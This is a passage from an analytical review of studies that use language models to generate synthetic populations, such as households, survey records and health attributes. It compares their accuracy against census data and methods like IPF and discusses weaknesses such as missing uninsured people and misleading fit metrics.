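| Age by household composition | 53 | 0.553 |

Jones and colleagues call the agreement strong in all cases, which seems too generous because a population can have a high R² without getting the associations right. In the minibus town, the independence table has 60 older people without a car instead of 111, yet its R² across the four cells is about 0.94, mainly because both tables have one very large cell and three small ones. The R² of 0.948 for household size by gender is also unimpressive, because men and women each make up roughly half the people in households of most sizes, so almost any population with the right totals would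 score well.

The lower figures are more informative. The table of household composition by size has an R² of only 0.67, even though some combinations are correct by definition (a couple always has two members). The worst table for the full 42,500 households had an R² of 0.573, so small samples are not the main reason for the low figures. Jones and colleagues do not report the R² of a population built by assuming the variables are independent, so it is unclear how much GPT-4o's training contributed to any of these figures.

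They also checked ages within families. In the census, the age gap between opposite-sex partners follows a bell curve centred on the man being one year older. In the synthetic population it has two peaks, one with the man two years older and one with him two years younger, and there are no same-age couples. Parents' ages at the birth of a child are closer to the census, but too many births are to parents in their late twenties and too few to parents in their late thirties.

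None of these couples would break a rule. When Jones and colleagues tested nine models, no record failed the demographic rules. Every household had exactly one head, no child lived alone, and parents were always older than their children. The only records rejected were malformed. The lack of same-age couples would hardly affect a traffic simulation, but it could affect a simulation of survivors' pensions, whose cost depends on how long one partner outlives the other.

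Jones and colleagues think that adding age gaps to the feedback would correct them. That is likely, because the loop works well for other totals. But the modeller would need the real distribution of age gaps, and could then no longer use it as a held-out check.

### Dar es Salaam: conflicting sources

Dar es Salaam is closer to the situation Jones and colleagues designed the method for. The age and gender targets were projections for the city in 2025. Household sizes came from a 2022 survey and covered all of urban mainland Tanzania. Household composition figures were national estimates based on a 2015 survey.

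These sources disagree about the share of one-person households, which is 14.5% in the household size figures and 9.6% in the composition figures. GPT-4o generated 25,000 households with 96,775 people, and 12.8% of the households had one person. Jones and colleagues conclude that the method gives conflicting targets equal weight, but one result can't establish that, and 12.8% is closer to 14.5% than to 9.6%.

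A modeller may not want a compromise between the two figures. The 14.5% comes from a newer survey of urban areas and the 9.6% from an older estimate for a largely rural country, so 14.5% is probably closer to the truth for the city. Jones and colleagues did not tell the model which source to trust. A modeller who can rank the sources would do better to decide which figure to use before generating the population.

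Households of nine or more people should have made up 3.6% of the 25,000 households, or 900, but the synthetic population had only about a dozen (0.05%). The missing households would have contained around 8,000 people, equivalent to 8% of the synthetic population. Their absence could matter a great deal in an epidemic model, because infection spreads easily among people who live together. The overall SRMSE for household size was 0.192, a typical error of about 2 percentage points per group, which does not show that one group was nearly absent.

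The fit was better for age (0.082), gender (0.009) and composition (0.146). But Jones and colleagues had no microdata for Dar es Salaam, and they report no held-out check of which ages live together or how large each type of family is. They describe the population as coherent and plausible, but the rules can only partly confirm this. The Newcastle results are the best available guide to the accuracy of the Dar es Salaam population, though they may overstate it, because English-language text contains much more about British households than about Tanzanian ones.

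### Comparison with iterative proportional updating

Iterative proportional updating (IPU) reweights real households, so Jones and colleagues could not use it in Dar es Salaam. They compared the two methods in a Newcastle neighbourhood of 883 households, generating 20 populations with each. For IPU they used a 10% census sample, which gave each household's location only as the North East of England.

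| SRMSE | GPT-4o with feedback | IPU |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.013 | 0.058 |
| Gender | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Household size | 0.064 | 0.074 |
| Household composition | 0.206 | 0.081 |
| Mean of the four | 0.072 | 0.056 |

GPT-4o was closer on three of the four targets, but its error on composition was so large that IPU did better on average. IPU finished in under 1.5 seconds at negligible cost, while GPT-4o took 15 minutes and cost £1.91 per run.

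The comparison covers only the fitted totals. Comparing cross-tabulations would probably have favoured IPU even more, because its households come from real families in the region. But GPT-4o can give every person an exact age, while the census sample gave ages only in six broad bands.

Jones and colleagues did not compare their method with others that work without microdata, though they cite several, the earliest from 2010. *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* describes a more recent one, which uses a constraint solver. For the French district of Mulhouse, the solver exactly matched seven of eight target distributions, missing only age. It generated individuals without grouping them into households, and its user has to supply any associations. Still, a solver is a safer choice than a language model if the aim is only to match totals. A language model might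 supply realistic associations, but the Newcastle cross-tabulations are only moderate evidence that GPT-4o does.

### The choice of model

Jones and colleagues chose GPT-4o after asking nine models to generate 800 households each. Fit is the mean JS divergence from the targets, so a lower value is better. The costs date from September 2025, and the last three models ran on a local computer without fees.

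| Model | JS divergence | Minutes | Pence per household | Households completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.008 | 129 | 0.58 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.008 | 772 | 2.44 | 83.5% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.009 | 503 | 0.02 | 100% |
| Grok-3 | 0.037 | 28 | 0.28 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.049 | 19 | 0.23 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.224 | 22 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.313 | 264 | – | 30.5% |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.331 | 1,087 | – | 3.5% |
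| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.362 | 703 | – | 1.9% |

The three models with the best fit are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. This probably helps them compare the current shares to the targets, but it takes time. The cost given for Grok-3-mini looks too low for a model that took over eight hours, and may not include the text of its reasoning. GPT-4o was a compromise between fit, speed and cost. o3-mini made no errors and its divergence was about a sixth of GPT-4o's, but it cost two and a half times as much.

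The Newcastle and Dar es Salaam results therefore understate how well even the models of early 2025 could match targets, and newer reasoning models would probably do at least as well. It is unclear whether newer models would also write more realistic families, because Jones and colleagues report cross-tabulations and partner ages only for GPT-4o.

### Prompt wording and batch size

Small changes to the prompt made a large difference. Jones and colleagues used a language model to reword their prompt 15 ways, and tried each version with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-3 on 500 households. They counted a run as a failure if fewer than 450 households were valid. GPT-4o failed with 8 of the 15 prompts, mostly because its output was malformed. Grok-3 never failed, and its fit varied relatively little. GPT-4o-mini failed once but had the largest errors.

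No model was best with every wording. GPT-4o achieved the lowest SRMSE in the test, 0.093, with one prompt, but Grok-3 was ahead by up to 0.218 with others. Jones and colleagues recommend trying several wordings, choosing the one that fits best, and repeating the test whenever the model changes. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because they measure fit on the targets, and that measure was misleading in Robinson's test. A modeller should also keep some cross-tabulation out of the prompt and use it to compare wordings.

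Jones and colleagues also varied the number of households GPT-4o generated per request from 1 to 35, running each batch size ten times on the Newcastle targets. Compared with single households, batches of ten cut the time by 59% and the cost by 70%, and reduced the mean SRMSE from 0.133 to 0.089. They also produced more household types. But the fit for household composition, already the weakest for GPT-4o, got worse despite the better average. Requests for more than 20 households often returned the wrong number, and at 35 more than 40% failed.

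### The cost of a whole country

Time and cost rise in proportion to the number of households. Jones and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that a synthetic UK population of 69 million would cost about £70,000 with GPT-4o at one household per request. Generating households in batches of ten would cut this by 70%, to about £21,000. For comparison, *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2025) puts the cost of generating Seoul's 9.3 million residents from a few example records at about $15,000.

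Generating a modest number of households and using them as the microdata for IPU might take less computation. Jones and colleagues suggest this for future work, mainly to correct the remaining errors in the totals, and *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) tries a similar combination with health surveys. This only works if the model has written sufficiently varied households. To reach the target in Dar es Salaam, IPU would have to copy each of the dozen or so largest households about 70 times. In Newcastle, it could not produce any same-age couples because there were none to copy.

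Repeating the study exactly may already be impossible. Jones and colleagues ran the six larger models on Microsoft's cloud service. By June 2026, Microsoft had retired both Grok models and scheduled the other four for retirement by 1 October. The prompts, targets and example outputs remain in Newcastle University's data archive, so other researchers can still examine the synthetic households. They would need a newer model to generate new households on the same service, and the prompt tests suggest that they would have to rework the prompts for it.

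## LLMSynthor and Seoul: published tables or real records as the starting point

In Newcastle, the feedback loop covered only single characteristics, so GPT-4o had to supply every association between them. LLMSynthor also includes combinations of characteristics in the feedback. Tang, Kong and Sun introduced the method in *Large Language Models for Data Synthesis* (2025). Tang, Kong and colleagues revised the paper as *LLMSynthor* (2025), which appeared at KDD 2026, a data-mining conference. A Korean study instead trained a small language model on about 50,000 real survey records. Both methods need more than population totals, though this is easy to miss with LLMSynthor.

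### Naming the dependencies

Each round of LLMSynthor uses the language model twice. First, the model receives a summary of every variable and outputs up to three groups of variables that it predicts are related, such as age and car ownership. A program then compares the synthetic data with the target table for each variable and each group.

In the second step, the model reads the differences and writes proposals. Each proposal gives one complete combination of values, the number of records to add, and a reason that refers to the target frequencies. An example is "over 65, no car, 15 records". For a numerical variable such as income, the proposal gives a range, and the program draws values at random within it. The program then creates the records, adds them to the pool and starts the next round.

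This requires less generated text than having the model write every record, because a proposal for 500 people is no longer than a proposal for five. It also limits variety, because the default settings of five proposals per round and 100 rounds build the whole population from at most 500 templates.

Tang and colleagues describe the language model in the first step as a "nonparametric copula simulator". A copula is what remains of a joint distribution once the marginal distributions have been taken out. To find it for age and income, one replaces each person's age with their rank in the population, does the same for income, and looks at how the ranks combine. The copula gives, for instance, the share of people who are in both the youngest tenth and the poorest tenth, whatever the actual ages and incomes are. In symbols,

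F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

where F is the share of people with an age up to x and an income up to y, F₁ and F₂ are the shares for age and income taken alone, and C is the copula. Under independence, C simply multiplies the two shares. In the minibus town that gives 30% × 20%, or 6%, which is the 60 older people without a car. With the association from the regional survey, the same two shares give 11.1%.

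A copula is therefore what someone with only totals is missing, and a language model that could supply one would be very useful. But LLMSynthor prompts the model only for the names of related variables. The strength and direction of each relationship come from the target tables, so "copula simulator" overstates the model's role.

### One round of correction

Suppose the minibus council does have the full table of age by car ownership, and LLMSynthor has so far generated 200 residents whose age and car ownership are independent. The model now has to propose 50 more.

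| | Over 65, no car | Over 65, car | 65 or under, no car | 65 or under, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target share | 11.1% | 18.9% | 8.9% | 61.1% |
| Records so far | 12 | 48 | 28 | 112 |
| Share so far | 6% | 24% | 14% | 56% |
| New proposals | 15 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Records after the round | 27 | 48 | 28 | 147 |
| Share after the round | 10.8% | 19.2% | 11.2% | 58.8% |

The first and last groups have too few people, so a good pair of proposals puts all 50 records there. The TVD falls from 10.2 percentage points to 2.6. The share without a car rises to 22%, slightly above its 20% target, which the next round would have to correct. The loop never deletes a record, so an oversized group's share falls only as the other groups grow. Corrections also have less effect as the pool grows, since 50 records make up a fifth of a pool of 250 but only 1% of a pool of 5,000.

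Both totals were already exactly right before this round, so a loop that compared only totals would have found nothing to correct.

Tang and colleagues prove that the errors eventually fall below any chosen tolerance, but the proof depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that each new batch is, on average, closer to the target than the existing pool. Another is that a dataset which matches all the summary tables follows the true distribution. In the minibus town, 201 different tables match the two totals, so the second assumption is reasonable only if the summary tables already contain the associations that matter.

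### The shopping data

Tang and colleagues first tested LLMSynthor on invented shopping records, so that they would know the true relationships. Under their rules, men under 35 bought electronics half the time, women under 35 bought clothes half the time, and people aged 55 or over mostly bought food and drink. Price depended on the type of product, and payment method depended on whether the customer lived in a developed or a developing area. The researchers drew 2,000 records from these rules and trained five other generators on them, including GReaT, which fine-tunes a language model, and TabSyn, a diffusion model. LLMSynthor used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, without further training.

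The table gives each variable's distance from the 2,000 records, measured by TVD for the first four variables and Wasserstein distance for the last two.

| | LLMSynthor | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Type of area | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Product category | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Payment method | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Age, in years | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Price, on a scale from 0 to 2,000 | 12.8 | 113.2 |

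LLMSynthor came closest on all six, but some of these differences mean little. On gender, for example, the best of the other methods were already as close as one could reasonably expect. The share of men in a second sample of 2,000 customers drawn from the same rules would typically differ from the first sample's by about 1.3 percentage points, a TVD of 0.013. LLMSynthor's TVD was 0.002, so it was matching chance deviations in the first sample as well as the underlying rules.

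The difference in price is too large to dismiss in this way. It is probably due in large part to the detail in the feedback. The program divides the real prices into six ranges with equal numbers of records, then splits the range with the largest shortfall into eight. The feedback therefore showed GPT-4.1-nano where expensive purchases were missing.

Tang and colleagues also report that LLMSynthor reproduced the relationships between variables best, but the target tables for those relationships came from the same 2,000 records. Once the model had named age, gender and product category as a group, the program calculated the true joint table for all three and reported where the synthetic data differed from it. The test is therefore mostly not one of inference. It shows that a language model can move synthetic data towards a known joint table, which is a harder version of what GPT-4o did with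 single characteristics in Newcastle.

In a variation closer to the council's problem, Tang and colleagues removed the joint tables and guided the model with single-variable distributions only. The model still matched the individual distributions accurately, but it reproduced the relationships between variables, such as age, gender and product, noticeably less well. The rules followed familiar stereotypes about who buys what, so a model with general knowledge had a fair chance of guessing them.

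For places with only aggregate statistics, Tang and colleagues suggest asking the language model to estimate the joint distributions and using those estimates as targets. This might work, but the loop would then steer the population towards the model's own guesses. A low final error would show that the population matched the guesses, but not whether the guesses were right.

### The South Carolina households

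The second test used real households from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Tang and colleagues kept 15,380 households of two to five people in South Carolina (the first version of the paper says Southern California). Each record had four household variables, such as the number of vehicles and whether the family owned its home, and five for each member: age, race, education, employment and income.

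GPT-4.1-nano again received tables calculated from the real records, showing the distribution of every variable and the joint distributions for the groups it selected in each round. These tables are much more detailed than ordinary published totals, because a census office publishes some cross-tabulations but does not produce a new one for each model request.

Tang and colleagues compared LLMSynthor with three specialised methods that learn from household records. CP breaks down a large table of counts into simpler components, HMM sorts households and their members into hidden classes, and NVI fits similar classes with neural networks. LLMSynthor had to discard 13.3% of the households it generated, against 57.8% to 96.8% for the other three. This is the best evidence that the language model's prior knowledge helped. The specialised methods had learned from complete records and still combined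 people into implausible households, whereas GPT-4.1-nano had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about families. But GPT-4.1-nano was also given the joint tables, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of its training.

The other comparison consisted of 16 questions that a policy analyst might ask of the population. LLMSynthor gave the closest answer to 10 of them. Here are six of the 16:

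| | Real | LLMSynthor | CP | HMM | NVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income of households with a Black member | $58,400 | $54,300 | $103,100 | $89,400 | $79,100 |
| Households with both a child and someone aged 65 or over | 3% | 3% | 22% | 17% | 20% |
| Average age in owned homes minus average age in rented homes, in years | 14.9 | 20.7 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Couples with two earners | 12% | 17% | 1% | 9% | 16% |
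| Households with more dependants than working-age members | 31% | 38% | 23% | 24% | 30% |
| Poor households headed by a single woman | 7% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 4% |

The specialised methods failed badly on some questions. They produced six or seven times too many households with both children and older people, and almost no age difference between owners and renters. LLMSynthor got the number of these households right but overstated the age difference by nearly six years. Its errors on the last three rows are less severe but would still matter. An agency using it to plan support for poor households headed by single women would have overestimated their number by about 44%.

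The paper groups the questions into six categories and states that LLMSynthor had the lowest average error in each, but its own figures show an exception. On mobility, the average relative error was 0.24 for NVI and 0.35 for LLMSynthor. One mobility question, similar to the one about the minibus, was how many households include someone aged 65 or over and have no vehicle. The true share was about 1%, and LLMSynthor was off by 38% of that figure and NVI by 16%.

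Averaging relative errors also exaggerates some of LLMSynthor's gains. In the equity category, its average error was 0.25 and the next best method's was 4.23. Most of that gap comes from one question with a true answer of about 2%, for which all three specialised methods gave 18%.

Nobody gave the model these 16 answers as targets, so they are partly a held-out check. How far they are held out depends on the groups GPT-4.1-nano named, because if it grouped age with home ownership in some round, it was given the real relationship between them. Tang and colleagues also took the answers from the same households as the tables, so the test doesn't show how the method would do on a population whose records were unavailable.

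LLMSynthor makes most sense for an organisation that has individual records but cannot release them. The organisation could calculate the tables internally and publish the synthetic households. Tang and colleagues argue that working from summary statistics reduces the risk of exposing a real person, but acknowledge that the method has no formal privacy guarantee. Detailed joint tables can contain cells with only one or two people, so they need protection too.

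In a third test, on 30,000 trips in Tokyo, the model's own assumptions were easier to see. The synthetic residents went out to eat and shop more between 6 and 9 a.m. than people did in the real data. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the model's built-in assumptions about morning routines, and suggest that such deviations could reveal or correct biases in the real data. This is possible because the activity data came from check-ins on a phone app, but an analyst can't tell a correction from an error without a third source. Adding one sentence about an evening concert at the Tokyo Dome produced a surge of trips to the stadium. Predicting the size of the crowd and how people will travel is harder than predicting that a concert will draw one.

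### The Korean survey records

*A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, by Sung Yoo Lim and colleagues, starts from individual records instead of tables. Its data cover all of South Korea, although its cost estimate is for Seoul. Lim and colleagues merged the national travel surveys of 2010, 2016 and 2021 into just over a million records with 13 attributes, including age, income, type of work, car ownership and main means of travel. They treated these records as the whole population and trained their model on a random 5% of them.

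With 13 attributes, even 50,000 records contained only 11.7% of the attribute combinations in the full data. Those were the common ones, so they accounted for 56.4% of the people. The other 43.6% had combinations missing from the sample, and a method that only copies or reweights sampled people, as IPF does, cannot produce those combinations.

Lim and colleagues turned each record into short sentences of the form "The respondent's age group is...". They then fine-tuned a reduced version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by continuing its training on these sentences. The reduced version has 82 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

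A language model writes from left to right, so each attribute can depend only on those already written. If income comes before age, the income can't depend on whether the person is a child. Lim and colleagues chose the order with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which attributes depend directly on which others, learned from the sample. In their network, education status leads to age group and type of work. Age group leads to household size, which leads to household income, which leads to car ownership and type of home. The training sentences listed attributes in this order. For comparison, the researchers trained a second version with the attributes in random order.

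### Feasible people and diverse people

The Korean study counts a generated person as feasible if someone in the million records has exactly the same 13 attributes, whereas some other studies use logical rules. Diversity is the share of people in the million records whose combination of attributes appears in the synthetic population. Each method generated about a million people.

| | Feasibility | Diversity | Error on single attributes | Error on pairs |
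|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the 5% sample | 100% | 56.4% | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Variational autoencoder | 73.6% | 81.5% | 0.037 | 0.089 |
| Generative adversarial network | 81.4% | 80.8% | 0.032 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o with example records | 84.6% | 50.2% | 0.220 | 0.617 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, random order | 90.8% | 80.3% | 0.165 | 0.394 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, network order | 95.3% | 76.0% | 0.249 | 0.604 |

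The second and third rows are neural networks trained only on the sample. The error measure is a form of SRMSE that divides each group's error by that group's real share, so these figures are not comparable with those for Newcastle.

The two goals conflict because the sample doesn't distinguish between rare combinations and impossible ones. A 70-year-old student who cycles to university may be absent from 50,000 records by chance, while a six-year-old car owner is absent because there are none. A generator that departs further from the sample produces more of both kinds of combination. Copying the sample is the opposite extreme, which gives perfect feasibility but no new combinations.

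Fine-tuned GPT-2 balanced feasibility and diversity better than the other neural networks. With the Bayesian network's order, its feasibility was 14 percentage points higher than the adversarial network's, and its diversity was about five points lower. But the random order had a slightly better overall score, a kind of average of feasibility and diversity (85.2% against 84.6%), and smaller errors on the totals. The Bayesian network's order therefore made the population more feasible but less diverse, without a clear improvement overall.

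A modeller can also adjust the balance after choosing an order by changing the temperature, which determines how strongly the model prefers its most likely next word. If the model gives one type of home a probability of 80% and another 20%, it will choose the first about 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 67% of the time at a temperature of 2. Lower temperatures produce more typical people and fewer impossible ones. The modeller can also change the number of passes through the training records. More passes raise feasibility and reduce diversity, because the model sticks more closely to the combinations in the sample.

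The feasibility scores are probably somewhat too low. South Korea has about 50 million people, and some of them must have combinations of attributes that do not occur in a million records, so even a new sample of real Koreans would score below 100%. This lowers the scores of all the generators, but most of all those that produce more rare combinations.

The network order had the best feasibility of any generator but the worst fit on single attributes, several times worse than the other neural networks. A planner who needs the right number of car owners would so have to correct the totals afterwards, for example by reweighting the synthetic people with IPF.

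GPT-4o's result is the most relevant to people who have no records to train on. Each request gave it 150 real examples and detailed instructions about Korean demographics, which is far more information than a set of totals. It still produced only 40,666 different combinations in a million people. Its output was less diverse than the copied sample, and copying would also have covered more of the population. This fits the finding in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* that models with little information reduce real people to a few types. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

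### Cost and data

One argument for the small model is that it is cheaper to run than GPT-4o. On a single high-end gaming graphics card, fine-tuning took about two hours and generating a million people took at most four, so generating Seoul's 9.3 million residents would take about a day and a half. The study's itemised table puts the cost of the same job with GPT-4o at $9,409, although the figure in its text is $15,000. Both figures are estimates at April 2025 prices, and Lim and colleagues did not actually generate Seoul's population. Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 774 million parameters, took much longer and were no better.

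Lim and colleagues expected a pretrained model to recognise plausible combinations missing from the sample, because it had learned from general text how age, work and income go together. If that knowledge were the main reason the small model succeeded, a larger model with more of it should have done somewhat better, but it did not. GPT-2 may have had all the relevant knowledge even at its smallest size, as they suggest, or most of the useful information may have come from the 50,000 records. Training the same network from scratch would help to settle this, but the comparison did not include such a model.

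Totals cannot replace those survey records, because fine-tuning needs data on complete individuals. A planner who has such a survey can already use IPF, but the language model adds people the survey happened to miss. The method would not run in Dar es Salaam, which lacks such records.

*SemaPop* (Qin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) combined a language model with an adversarial network. Qwen3-8B turned each individual record into a persona, a short description of the person's way of life, and a numerical encoding of that text guided the network. Feasibility was 74.0% with the personas and 60.5% without them, while diversity stayed at about 93%. Personas unrelated to the individual records reduced feasibility to 45.9%, so the content of the descriptions mattered. Editing the personas gave uneven control. Removing references to public transport from frequent users' personas cut their trips sharply,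 but adding such references for people who rarely used it had almost no effect. The records treated as real in this test came from a published synthetic population of Sweden, built from 2018 statistics, in which household size has 61 different values and the number of children in a household has 39. A generated family with an absurd number of children could therefore count as feasible if the earlier model had produced one like it.

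## Colorado and Mississippi: AI-written health surveys fitted to the census

The Korean study needed about 50,000 real survey records to train its model, and the resulting population still didn't match some totals. A planner without any records could instead have a language model generate the survey data and use IPF, which rescales a seed until its totals match the targets, to correct the proportions. Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested this with health surveys for two American states in *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*.

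Combining the methods makes sense in theory because each compensates for the other's weaknesses. But IPF also carries over any errors in the seed, including the absence of people the language model didn't generate.

### Building the populations

Anderson and colleagues imitated the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a telephone survey that asks more than 400,000 American adults a year about their health. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, write records for residents of Colorado and Mississippi in batches of 75. The paper's title calls the method "zero-shot" because the prompts contained no target figures or example records.

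Each record had 14 variables: age, sex, race, education, income, health insurance, general health, diabetes, heart disease, depression, body mass index (BMI), smoking, exercise and flu vaccination. IPF weighted the records so that the totals for the first five variables matched the census in every tract, a neighbourhood of a few thousand people. A program then copied the records according to their weights, which produced 4.4 million synthetic people for Colorado and 2.2 million for Mississippi. Each copy kept the values the model had written for the other nine variables, which were the inferred attributes.

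For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on real answers to the 2023 BRFSS. That makes six populations, three for each state.

### Errors before and after fitting

The table shows the JS divergence from the real distributions, where 0 is a perfect match. The first two columns of figures are averages across the two models and two states, and the last is an average across the two populations built from real answers.

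| | Fitted to the census | AI-written, before fitting | AI-written, after fitting | Real answers, after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Age | Yes | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Race | Yes | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| Education | Yes | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.036 |
| Income | Yes | 0.045 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Insurance | No | 0.129 | 0.104 | 0.002 |
| Diabetes | No | 0.054 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
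| Heart disease | No | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Smoking | No | 0.043 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Depression | No | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| General health | No | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| BMI | No | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Exercise | No | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Flu vaccination | No | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.041 |

Sex and age were nearly exact, and fitting reduced the average error for most of the other variables. The models also correctly predicted the direction of most major differences between the two states without being given any figures, so their answers were not just those of generic Americans.

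Insurance had by far the highest mean divergence both before fitting (0.129) and after (0.070). In the paper's table, the mean after fitting is more than three times the next highest of the 14, although the text calls it the lowest. The fall overstates the improvement in the AI-written populations, because the later average includes the two populations built from real answers, which had almost no error on insurance. For the four AI-written populations alone, the mean fell only to 0.104.

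With Gemini's records, the divergence for race was still 0.021 in Colorado and 0.027 in Mississippi after fitting, even though race was one of the fitted variables. The same procedure reproduced race almost perfectly from real answers. Gemini may have written too few combinations of race with income and education for IPF to match all the totals at once.

The real answers did worse than the AI-written ones on education and flu vaccination. Anderson and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including noise in the survey and side effects of copying the records. For flu vaccination, the real answers' divergence was almost the same in both states (0.041 and 0.040), which looks more like a mismatch in how the datasets coded the answers than like noise. If so, GPT-4.1's lower divergence in Colorado (0.001) is weak evidence that its answers were better than the real ones.

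### The missing uninsured

GPT-4.1 wrote no uninsured people. IPF can't add a group that is absent from the seed, so the fitted populations had none either.

The missing group is large. The Census Bureau brief *Health Insurance Coverage by State* (Carter, 2025) reports that 9.2% of people aged 19 to 64 in Colorado and 15.2% in Mississippi had no health insurance in 2023. Across all ages, the rates were 6.7% and 10.3%. At the all-age rates, populations of 4.4 million and 2.2 million should include roughly 295,000 and 227,000 uninsured people.

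GPT-4.1's records included no uninsured people in any batch, and chance is very unlikely to explain this. If 10.3% of people are uninsured, a random sample of 75 people will contain no uninsured person about once in 3,500 attempts. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019) uses the term "sampling zero" for a kind of person who exists but whom a survey happened to miss. Interviewing more people will eventually fill such a gap, but asking GPT-4.1 for more batches would probably have produced only more insured people.

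The mix of coverage among insured people was wrong too. GPT-4.1's JS divergence for Mississippi was 0.178 before fitting. For comparison, leaving out a group that makes up 10% of the population, while keeping everyone else in proportion, gives a divergence of about 0.05. GPT-4.1 had overestimated how many people had an employer's plan and how many were on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Fitting reduced both excesses, and the divergence fell to 0.121.

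State policy may partly explain why GPT-4.1 did worse in Mississippi than in Colorado, where its divergence before fitting was 0.086. Carter notes that Colorado had expanded Medicaid eligibility by 2014 and that Mississippi had not by the start of 2024. A model that treats poor adults as enrolled in Medicaid will therefore be wrong more often in Mississippi. But Gemini's error was about the same in both states, so policy can't be the full explanation.

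A modeller could have caught the problem by fitting insurance as well. The census publishes insurance totals for tracts, and Von Hoene, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of A Spatial Microsimulation Framework for Small-Area Estimation*, used them as targets when they fitted real BRFSS answers in Florida and New York. GPT-4.1's records contained no uninsured people, so IPF could not have matched the uninsured total and the failure would have been obvious. Gemini's records seem to have included some uninsured people, so the extra target could have corrected their number, but insurance would no longer have been available as a held-out check.

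The usual workaround for an empty cell in a seed, putting a small number in it, doesn't help much here. IPF could then scale up a count of uninsured people, but there would still be no record to copy, so someone would have to decide how old, poor and ill these people are.

Policy questions often concern such combinations. Von Hoene and colleagues used their Florida population to map the share of adults in each tract who had both heart disease and no insurance. A health department that made the same map from GPT-4.1's records would conclude that no such people exist, even if the records matched the true rate of heart disease.

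### How fitting can make an attribute worse

Fitting raised the divergence for BMI in GPT-4.1's Mississippi records from 0.008, which is very good, to 0.048. In Colorado, it rose from 0.024 to 0.043. BMI was not a fitted variable, so nothing constrained its distribution when IPF changed the weights.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 40% of adults in a state have low incomes, and 45% of them are obese, compared with 35% of everyone else. The overall obesity rate is 39%. A language model generates records in which only 20% of adults have low incomes, but it exaggerates the link with obesity, so 60% of them are obese. Among its other records, 34% are obese. Its overall obesity rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 34%, or 39.2%, which looks very accurate despite these errors.

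IPF now doubles the weight of the low-income group to match the census. The obesity rate becomes 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 34%, or 44.4%. The income shares are now right, but the obesity rate is five points too high because the model had made two errors that cancelled each other out, and IPF removed only one.

The Mississippi results fit this pattern, although they don't prove it. Fitting made a large correction to GPT-4.1's income shares there, reducing their divergence from 0.102 to 0.032. The same correction could also improve an attribute, and smoking improved from 0.093 to 0.023. Anderson and colleagues did not test which associations in the records were wrong, so they can't say in advance which attributes fitting will help. They conclude that checking the AI-written survey alone is not enough, because GPT-4.1 had the best average of the four sets of records in Colorado and the worst in Mississippi,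 and after fitting the two were almost level.

### Checks by census tract

The researchers also compared each tract's inferred share of people with insurance, and its inferred share in fair or poor health, with outside figures. The table gives the correlations.

| | Real answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, Colorado | 0.592 | 0.216 | −0.084 |
| Insurance, Mississippi | 0.476 | 0.264 | 0.025 |
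| General health, Colorado | 0.830 | 0.744 | 0.773 |
| General health, Mississippi | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.857 |

On insurance, the AI-written populations gave almost no useful information about which neighbourhoods had more uninsured people. GPT-4.1's correlations were very close to zero, and it is rather odd that they could be calculated at all. If none of its records were uninsured, every tract should have been 100% insured, and a correlation with a constant is undefined. Some records, perhaps those with an unclear answer, must have counted as uninsured at this stage.

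On general health, both models' answers did nearly as well as the real answers in Colorado and better in Mississippi. The models tended to overstate people's health, but they correctly identified many of the areas where health was worse.

The sources of the outside figures make this result less impressive than it looks. Insurance rates came from the American Community Survey, in which people report their coverage, and general health figures came from PLACES, a set of local estimates from the US public health agency, CDC. The PLACES estimates come from a model that uses BRFSS answers to estimate how health varies with age, sex, race, education and county poverty, then applies those relationships to the census population of each small area. According to CDC's *PLACES Data FAQs*, the estimate for an area depends mainly on its demographic characteristics.

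A population made with IPF does too. Every tract draws on the same pool of records, so two tracts with the same mix of age, sex, race, education and income will have about the same health. The language model therefore only has to generate records in which older and poorer people tend to be less healthy, and fitting them to the census totals produces the differences between tracts. A model that doubled every difference between tracts would have the same correlation, so this test can't detect the kind of exaggeration that Robinson found.

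Von Hoene and colleagues' work in Florida and New York suggests how much a comparison with PLACES overstates the accuracy of this kind of estimate. Across 11 health conditions, their county estimates from real survey answers had a mean correlation of 0.84 with PLACES in both states. The correlation with direct survey estimates for the same counties was only 0.54 in Florida and 0.50 in New York.

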